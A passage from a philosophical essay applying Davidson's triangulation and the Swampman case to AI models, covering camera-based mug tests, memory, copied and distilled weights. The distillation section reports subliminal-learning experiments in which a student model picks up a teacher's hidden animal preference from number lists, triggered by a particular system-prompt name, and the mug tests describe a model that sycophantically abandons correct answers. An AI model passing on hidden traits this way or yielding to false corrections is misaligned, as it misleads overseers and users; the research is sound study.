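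The point about norms matters most for triangulation, because a partner has to be able to treat an answer as wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros would say the standard a model applies comes from its developers and users. But a child also gets her standard for "table" from adults, and Davidson didn't count that against her. She eventually applies the standard herself, including to the adults. A model that tells a user they have misread a program is at least doing something similar.

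Astapova-Vyazmina (2026), in *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more directly Davidsonian case against chatbots. She compares them to Swampman and argues that without a history of interaction in a shared world, a system risks remaining a "semantic zombie". She imagines Davidson and his friends saying "Good evening" in the morning as a joke, and says a language model would need the joke explained, whereas a person would understand at once. The example is weak because she also imagines a new friend who needs the greeting explained, and because current models can often recognise a joke. Her better point, that a system must be able to pick out objects in a space it shares with people, counts against a text-only model but much less against one with a camera.

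Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, warns against exaggerating the difference between human speech and a model's output, which Davidson's defenders might explain by the intentions that a model lacks. Much human talk is automatic, with habit supplying a sentence that suits what came before. He suggests that if we call a model a stochastic parrot, we should be ready to apply the term to ourselves.

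He also describes a situation where habit doesn't help. A Czech and a German share a prison cell in São Paulo and have to agree on a plan, but neither knows more than a few words of Portuguese or of the other's language. They have to choose each word for its chance of being understood and fill the gaps with gestures. Someone who manages this is plainly working out what the other person means. Most conversations with chatbots are very different, because the training text contains countless exchanges like them. A smooth chat is therefore poor evidence of triangulation, and we learn more from conversations where a stock reply would fail.

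### One mug on the table

A blue mug sits on a table with its handle turned away from a model's camera. The user sits opposite and can see the handle. The model says, "That's a bowl." The user says, "No, it's a mug."

Two causal lines now lead back to the mug, one through the user's eyes and one through the camera. They meet there rather than at the image on the camera's sensor, because the user never sees that image. By the standard of Davidson's argument from distance, the model is in a better position than it was with the dog in the garden. But a shared cause doesn't show that the model is responding to it in the right way.

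If the model now says "You're right, it's a mug," it may be responding to the mug, to the user or to both. We can find out more by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What the model should do | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the mug with a real bowl while the user says nothing | Call it a bowl | It is repeating the last correction |
| The user points at a plate beside the mug and asks, "What's that?" | Name the plate | It isn't using the user's response to find the object |
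| The handle is in plain view and the user wrongly says, "That's a bowl" | Disagree and mention the handle | It is following the user and ignoring the object |
| Another cup appears with its far side hidden | Look behind it before naming it, or say that it can't tell | It hasn't connected its mistake with the hidden handle |

The false correction is especially useful for detecting a system that agrees with every objection. Such a system will seem to learn from its mistakes when the user is right, but a false correction will make it abandon a correct answer. To treat the disagreement as a sign that either it or the user is mistaken, the model has to check the mug.

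The model comes closest to responding to its own mistake when it deals with the hidden side of the next cup. If it asks the user to turn the cup round, or moves its camera, it is acting as though things might not be as they look. Training may simply have taught it to ask for another view in such cases, as a sceptic can say, but people also learn to look behind things, and nobody concludes from this that they are unaware they could be wrong.

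A reference game, in which one player describes an object and the other has to find it among several, would make the test harder. Suppose the user and the model take turns describing six oddly shaped mugs and come to call one "the penguin". If the model picks out the penguin from a new angle, and objects when the user applies the name to a different mug, its use of the name depends on the mug and on what the two have agreed. The model could not have got that agreement in advance from its training text or from the camera.

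Inspecting the model's inner states might remove doubts that tests of its behaviour can leave. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour. David Lewis, in his 1974 version of radical interpretation, started from all the physical facts about a person. For a neural network, Chalmers says, the corresponding facts include its weights, inner activity and history as well as its inputs and outputs. A researcher could look for a state that carries information about the handle, change that state, and see whether the model's answer changes even though the user has said the same thing. Under Davidson's rules, that evidence wouldn't count directly. This restriction seems needless, because the evidence is much easier to get for a model than for a brain.

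### Convergent cause

In *AI in society*, Quandt (2022) turns triangulation into a theory of teams of people and machines. Its central idea is convergent cause, in which the object and the second agent's response together cause the first agent's response, while the second agent responds to both the object and the first agent's response. In the mug example, the causes converge when the model's answer depends on both the mug and the user's objection, and the user's next remark depends on both the mug and that answer.

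Quandt begins with a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round chair legs and seems to be looking for dirt, and people describe it that way. But if it reports "dirt" whenever it sucks something up, we can ask whether it also means to collect soil, crumbs or fur. It doesn't distinguish them, and better sensors alone wouldn't give it the concept of dirt, which involves ideas such as being clean and being indoors.

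Quandt calls a machine a solitaire if it responds to objects on some occasions and to people on others, but doesn't respond to an object in light of someone else's response to it. He contrasts such a machine with a person who stands beside an expert on trees and admires what he takes to be an elm. When the expert says, "That is an oak," the person has a reason to look at the leaves again. A vacuum cleaner that stops when its owner presses a button and turns when it meets a wall responds to both, but it gets no information about the wall from its owner's action.

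Quandt allows degrees of convergence, which suits a system that passes some of the tests with the mug and fails others. He still thinks there is a threshold, because full triangulation requires language and concepts. He treats triangulation as sufficient for thought but leaves open whether it is necessary, which lets him avoid Davidson's hardest claim.

Quandt's proposal for measuring convergence is less convincing. He suggests studying how people respond to machines. The more readily and precisely people presume that a machine has some intention, he argues, the further its behaviour has converged with human action, at least as they see it. This could help explain why some teams work well together, but it has an obvious problem as a measure of triangulation, because people presume intentions very easily.

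Akoğlan gives some examples in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in a person's sentence and fitting parts of the sentence into prepared replies, yet it convinced some users that it was human. At the first Loebner Prize contest, a public version of Turing's test held in 1991, a program called PC Therapist persuaded five of the ten judges with whimsical remarks that made little sense as a conversation. Both programs drew strong responses from people without responding to any object those people could see.

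It is easy to get the person in the triangle to respond to the object in the light of the machine's response. Quandt's definition also requires the machine to respond to the object in the light of the person's response, and only tests that vary the object and the person's response separately can show whether it does.

A robot could do more of this itself by picking up the mug, turning it and finding the handle with its fingers. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss models that take in images and instructions and control a robot's movements. They think such systems come closer to what critics of disembodied AI have always asked for, but that it's too early to judge how well the approach will work. Triangulation doesn't require a body, though, if a camera can move or a user will turn the mug on request. A body would add more ways to expose the model's mistakes, such as a hand closing on nothing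 where the model predicted a handle.

### When the conversation ends

Suppose the model passes every test with the mug. The user closes the program and reopens it the next morning. The mug is on the table with its handle turned away, and the model says, "That's a bowl."

Correcting a model in conversation doesn't change its fixed weights. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that models are agents partly because a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. This lack of lasting change also looks like a serious problem for anyone who hopes that conversation will give a model the history Davidson required, because the model's corrections don't build on one another as a child's do.

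One reply is that a model learns while the conversation lasts, since the user's objections and any images from the camera affect what it says next. If the user says that she calls her mug "the bucket", the model can use the word that way for the next hour. When a model works on a task for hours, it may try a method, see it fail and avoid it later. This causal history is short, but it shapes what the model is disposed to do.

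Davidson's later account of communication strengthens this reply. As Quandt explains, Davidson distinguished a hearer's prior theory, which is what the hearer expects the speaker's words to mean given grammar, idioms and past uses, from the passing theory, which is how the hearer interprets the words on this occasion. For example, a constable in Shakespeare announces that his men have "comprehended two auspicious persons". The audience understands that they have apprehended two suspicious ones, although nobody's prior theory gives the words that meaning. Communication succeeds if speaker and hearer share a passing theory, which they may never use again.

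A model's fixed weights correspond roughly to a prior theory, and its use of the conversation so far to a passing theory. If communication requires only success on a single occasion, it doesn't matter that the model will have forgotten "the bucket" by tomorrow. But Davidson was describing people who already have thoughts when they meet, and he didn't say that a passing theory could give thoughts to something that had none.

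Developers can also let a program store notes. After the first conversation it might save the sentence "The user's blue mug has a handle that is easy to miss," and insert it at the start of the next. The model then gets the mug right because of its earlier mistake. People with severe amnesia use notebooks in much the same way, but they could read before the amnesia began, whereas the model's ability to understand the note is part of what is in dispute. A saved picture of the mug would help, but the model would have to interpret that too.

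Further training changes the weights themselves. A developer who trains a later version on saved conversations could give it a lasting disposition to check for hidden handles. Of the three, this is the closest to what happens in a child, but it is slow and indirect. The user's remark about her mug is mixed with a huge number of other people's remarks, and by the time it has any effect she may be talking to a different model.

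A thinker may not need a lasting history at all. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, not that it must already have done so. Ludwig reached the same conclusion about the castaway Robin. If this is right, a model that could respond to the mug, to the user and to its own mistake would meet the condition before anyone showed it a mug, and it wouldn't need to remember the exchange afterwards.

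For those who side with Davidson, it matters what the model had already gained from training. Developers often train image-reading models on captioned pictures. If a photograph of a mug has the caption "my favourite mug", two causal lines run from the same mug to the model, one through the camera and the picture, the other through a person and their words. That is more than a text-only model gets. But the person who wrote the caption wasn't responding to the model, and couldn't have corrected it if it had taken the mug for a bowl.

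Someone who loses the ability to form new memories still thinks, because the years before the loss shape what her words mean. A model with fixed weights would be in the same position if its training amounted to a suitable past. Otherwise, the conversation about the mug would have to supply all the missing history before the user closed the program.

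## Copied, distilled and accidental models

People sometimes compare language models with Swampman. The blog post *The Swampman in the Machine* calls a language model "a Swampman of Language", because the model has knowledge that people gained by living through events it never lived through. The comparison is partly right, since Swampman and a text-only model can both talk fluently about dogs without having met one, but they lack different things.

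Dogs play no part in explaining why Swampman's brain is as it is. If dogs had had six legs, the lightning could still have made exactly the same Swampman, whereas a model's training would have produced different weights. The model therefore has a long causal history, through human writing, that Swampman lacks. Swampman's advantage is that he has eyes, hands and objects around him from his first second, and Davidson thought he needed only time to acquire a causal history. A text-only model with fixed weights can run for ten years without its causal contact with dogs becoming any more direct.

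The blog post later allows that training may be a valid history of its own kind. It also wrongly describes the lightning as copying Davidson. In Davidson's story the match is a coincidence, whereas a copy depends on its original. The difference matters for models because a model's weights are a long list of numbers, and the same list could come from a training run, a copying program, a programmer or luck. Davidson and Millikan didn't discuss model weights, so any verdict on their behalf extends their views.

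### Training as natural selection

In teleosemantics, a state needs a function before it can have content, and functions come from selection or learning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can do for a model what natural selection does for animals. Traits that help animals survive tend to persist, and so do settings of the weights that reduce errors in prediction. The crucial difference, they say, is that mutations are random, whereas training works out which way to change each weight:

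new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Training changes each weight in whichever direction would reduce the loss, whereas natural selection acts on random mutations, many of which aren't improvements. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes give a system a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, since hearts would still be for pumping blood even if every mutation in their history had happened to be an improvement.

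Training also differs from natural selection in that it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, while selection sorts among many individuals, which leave more or fewer descendants. That makes training more like learning within a single life. Millikan and Neander would therefore object that a network has no evolved abilities for learning to build on.

The main objection is that training selects for predicting text, not for tracking things in the world, such as dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the familiar reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting text. Pumping blood is likewise a means to survival, but it is still the heart's function.

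But one of their own examples suggests a difficulty. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution kept these states because they helped toads catch flies, yet Neander holds that they represent small, dark, moving objects. A model's states respond to text, so by similar reasoning, a state that helps the model predict sentences about dogs might represent a pattern in the sentences, even though dogs are the reason the pattern was worth tracking.

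The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Shai and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe. They trained networks on symbols from a process with hidden states, each of which made some symbols more likely than others. Although the networks received only the symbols, their inner activity came to contain an orderly map of how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. It also contained information about the future beyond the next symbol. So training for prediction can favour tracking the hidden process that produces the symbols. That process was artificial, though, and the experiment doesn't settle whether a language model tracks dogs in this way.

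### A copied file

When a user downloads a model, a program copies the file to the user's disk bit by bit. If training had produced a different number anywhere in the original, the copy would contain that number too. Any dogs that helped to shape the original's weights therefore also helped to shape the copy's. If the original meets Davidson's requirement that thoughts trace back causally to samples of things, the copy does too.

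In teleosemantics, functions also pass from one generation to the next by copying. A newborn animal's heart is for pumping blood because the animal inherited copies of the genes that built its ancestors' hearts. Millikan even applies the idea to an ordinary person, writing that "John tomorrow will be a sort of copy of John today". Suppose a download error changes a few of a model's numbers, so that the copy prints nonsense about dogs. We can call this copy defective because it is supposed to be like the original, whereas a file that had the same contents by accident would not be supposed to be like anything.

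A copy of a model inherits the original's history. To run a model, a computer copies its weights from storage into memory, so every running model is a copy. If copying destroyed history, it would follow, absurdly, that no model anyone has used has a history.

Davidson's remarks about copied people are less clear. In *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), which reprints his essays on computers, he imagines reproducing the circuitry of someone's nervous system in a computer by a method that doesn't require understanding how the circuitry works. He says the computer would have "what were, or passed for, thoughts", but he doesn't say which. He also remarks that the builder of a molecular copy might not know what it thinks, which suggests that the copy thinks something, but he doesn't ask whether it inherits the original's past.

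Davidson's reasons for denying thoughts to Swampman suggest that a copied model inherits part of the original's past. If someone built a molecular copy of Davidson, it couldn't recognise or remember his friends, just as Swampman couldn't. But its word "house" would trace back to houses through Davidson. A copied model took no part in the original's conversations, but its word "dog" has the same origins as the original's.

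### Cats in a list of numbers

Developers also train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has produced. This method, distillation, makes the chain to the world longer:

dogs → people → writing → teacher → teacher's text → student

If sentences can connect a model with dogs at all, it isn't obvious why a longer chain should break the connection. A historian who relies on another historian can still write about Carthage. However, the student model is likely to pick up the teacher's mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the teacher even when the teacher is wrong about dogs.

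A teacher can also pass on dispositions that its text doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when it occurs. They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the continuations made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student never received the instruction about cats. They then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each. Some of the students trained this way came to favour cats.

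The method also worked with some other animals. Before training on the numbers, 8.9% of a small Qwen model's answers contained the word "wolf". After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure could rise to 50.4% with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used a training method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction is the product of a 1,000-by-r grid and an r-by-1,000 grid, where r is the rank. At rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. With the default prompt, the figure for wolves was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Subliminal learning disappeared when training could change all the weights.

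The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers at rank 8. When the test prompt called it Qwen instead, the figure was 0.9%. These results come from small models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it does this kind of training.

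The student could already use the word "cat" because of its own pretraining, and the numbers only made it use the word more often, so they didn't connect the student with cats. The teacher's fondness for cats also came from an instruction, not from meeting a cat. But the experiments show that a model's dispositions can have causes nobody would guess from reading its training data.

They also complicate the idea that training selects states as a means to prediction. Training rewarded the student only for matching the teacher's digits, and Nief and colleagues suggest that the student matched them partly by taking on the teacher's bias towards cats. If so, training favoured this bias because it helped predict numbers. It would be odd to say that the bias represents the numbers, and it had no history of helping the student say anything true about cats. So even if we know why training favoured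 a state, we may not know what the state is about.

### Weights that somebody wrote

A programmer could also choose a network's weights deliberately. Suppose she wants a tiny network to prefer "dog" to "cat" after the word "barks". She gives the connection from "barks" to "dog" a weight of 3 and the connection from "barks" to "cat" a weight of 0. If these are the only possible next words, then:

probability of "dog" = e³ / (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95

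Training on sentences about pets could produce the same two weights. For a more complicated task, the programmer could write rules in a programming language and use a compiler to translate them into weights.

The network would be much like Davidson's machine behind the terminal, but with numbers instead of rules. Its answers would depend on the programmer's knowledge of dogs, but it would have learned nothing itself, and Davidson held that a thinker must have learned a great deal.

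Hand-written weights may, however, have a better claim to represent things than trained ones. Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that designers' intentions can give a model's output meaning. His account fits this network better than it fits ChatGPT, because the programmer decided what each connection was for. She meant one of them to be about dogs, so there is less doubt about whether its function concerns the animal or a pattern in text. But the network has this function only because of her purposes, just as a hammer has its function only because of people's purposes. The same two weights could therefore have a clearer function if she wrote them than if training produced them, without being any closer to thought.

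Nobody could work out a billion weights this way. If the programmer read the weights off a trained model and typed them in, she would only be doing what a copying program does.

### Sixteen billion coin tosses

Suppose instead that a computer fills a file at random. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. If a fair coin toss settles each bit, the probability of matching a given model exactly is

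(1/2)^16,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−4,800,000,000

An accidental model is therefore as imaginary as Swampman, but it avoids one problem with his story. Millikan mentions biologists who object that large organic molecules can't form just because smaller ones collide, since the pieces won't stick together. A random file, however, can contain any series of bits.

The accidental model has no thoughts by Davidson's standard, and its states have no functions by Millikan's. Its printed words still have a link with English that Swampman's sounds lack, although this link doesn't help to show that the model thinks. The network only assigns probabilities to numbered tokens, and other software turns the chosen number into a word such as "dog". People built that software and compiled the list of tokens from real text.

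The LessWrong forum post *teleosemantics and swampman* distinguishes two ways in which something can be optimised. It is historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it, and structurally optimised if it has the structure we would expect such a process to produce. A trained model is both, but an accidental one is only structurally optimised. According to the post, we can choose which kind meaning requires, but either choice has an unwelcome consequence. If meaning requires history, Swampman's thoughts refer to nothing, at least at first. If structure is enough, gas particles that drift for an instant into the shape "1+1=2" mean something.

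One reader of the post tries to avoid both costs by noting that the gas has no sophisticated mechanism for producing or using the pattern, whereas Swampman's brain has mechanisms for both. An accidental model would also have them once a computer ran it. This is a good reply, but it gives up the central idea of teleosemantics, because it makes content depend on what the mechanisms do rather than on what they were selected to do.

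### Two files with the same bits

Imagine that one disk holds a trained model and another holds a file that, by chance, has the same bits. If we run both models with the same prompts and the same random numbers for choosing tokens, they will print the same answers. If thought requires a history, the trained model might think while the accidental one doesn't, and we couldn't find out which was which by testing the running systems.

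It isn't absurd for history to make a difference we can't see. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a photograph of one identical twin represents that twin and not the other, although it looks equally like both. That photograph still represents somebody, so a closer parallel to the accidental model is the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation in New Hampshire that resembled a face but wasn't a portrait, because nobody carved it. Yet we explain what people do by what they believe, whereas calling a rock a portrait doesn't explain anything the rock does. If a belief that bats can see helps explain the trained model's answers, it is hard to say why the same explanation shouldn't work for the accidental model.

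Suppose someone copies the trained file over the accidental one. The program writes 16 billion bits, each the same as the bit already there. The second disk now holds a copy of a trained model, and a copy has the same causal history as its original. So the copying may have turned something that couldn't think into something that could.

Davidson could accept this and say that, as with sunburn, history only determines what we can correctly call the physical states that cause the answers. But then the copying doesn't change why the model answers as it does, and many people expect the difference between thinking and not thinking to matter more than that. The paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who want to explain the mind in scientific terms, in which Swampman was the most important factor keeping them from adopting teleosemantics.

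Because the two models' files are identical, a radical interpreter would interpret both models in the same way, so radical interpretation again conflicts with the requirement of a causal history. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) traces this conflict to two incompatible accounts of meaning, each of which ties the meaning of words to how somebody responds to them.

### Where a file came from

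A follower of Davidson can answer that how a file came to exist is also evidence. Nobody can find the difference between the two files by testing the running models, but anyone could find it in the records of training and copying. Davidson required only that an interpreter *could* find out what a thinker thinks, and he didn't limit the interpreter to present behaviour.

Knowing a model's provenance can also alert us to behaviour we haven't tested. If we examined the wolf-loving student only with the prompt that called it Qwen, we would find almost no wolves in its answers and might conclude that nothing was unusual. If we knew that its training prompt had called it ChatGPT, we would know to test it with that prompt too.

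In that case, however, the student's past is only evidence of its dispositions, and two files with the same bits have the same dispositions whatever their pasts. So a model's past is worth investigating as evidence, but that doesn't show that thinking requires one.

The improbability of an accidental match is more helpful to Davidson. Anyone who found two identical files of a billion weights should conclude that one was copied from the other, or that both came from the same source. *The Swampman in the Machine* makes a related point using logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program for producing an object takes to run. A billion zeros and a random file both have little depth, because a short program can print the zeros almost at once, and the shortest program for the random file more or less contains the file and only has to print it. A deep object takes a lot of computation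 to produce even from its shortest description, so finding one is strong evidence of a long process. It isn't proof, because identical files have the same logical depth whatever their pasts.

Very small networks can match by accident. The two weights that connect "barks" with "dog" and "cat" take up 32 bits at 16 bits each, so a random pair would match them about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and a computer could make that many quickly. But nobody supposes that two weights can think. If two files are identical bit for bit and large enough that whether they can think is a serious question, they almost certainly share a past, so in practice Davidson's view will never imply that one thinks and the other doesn't.
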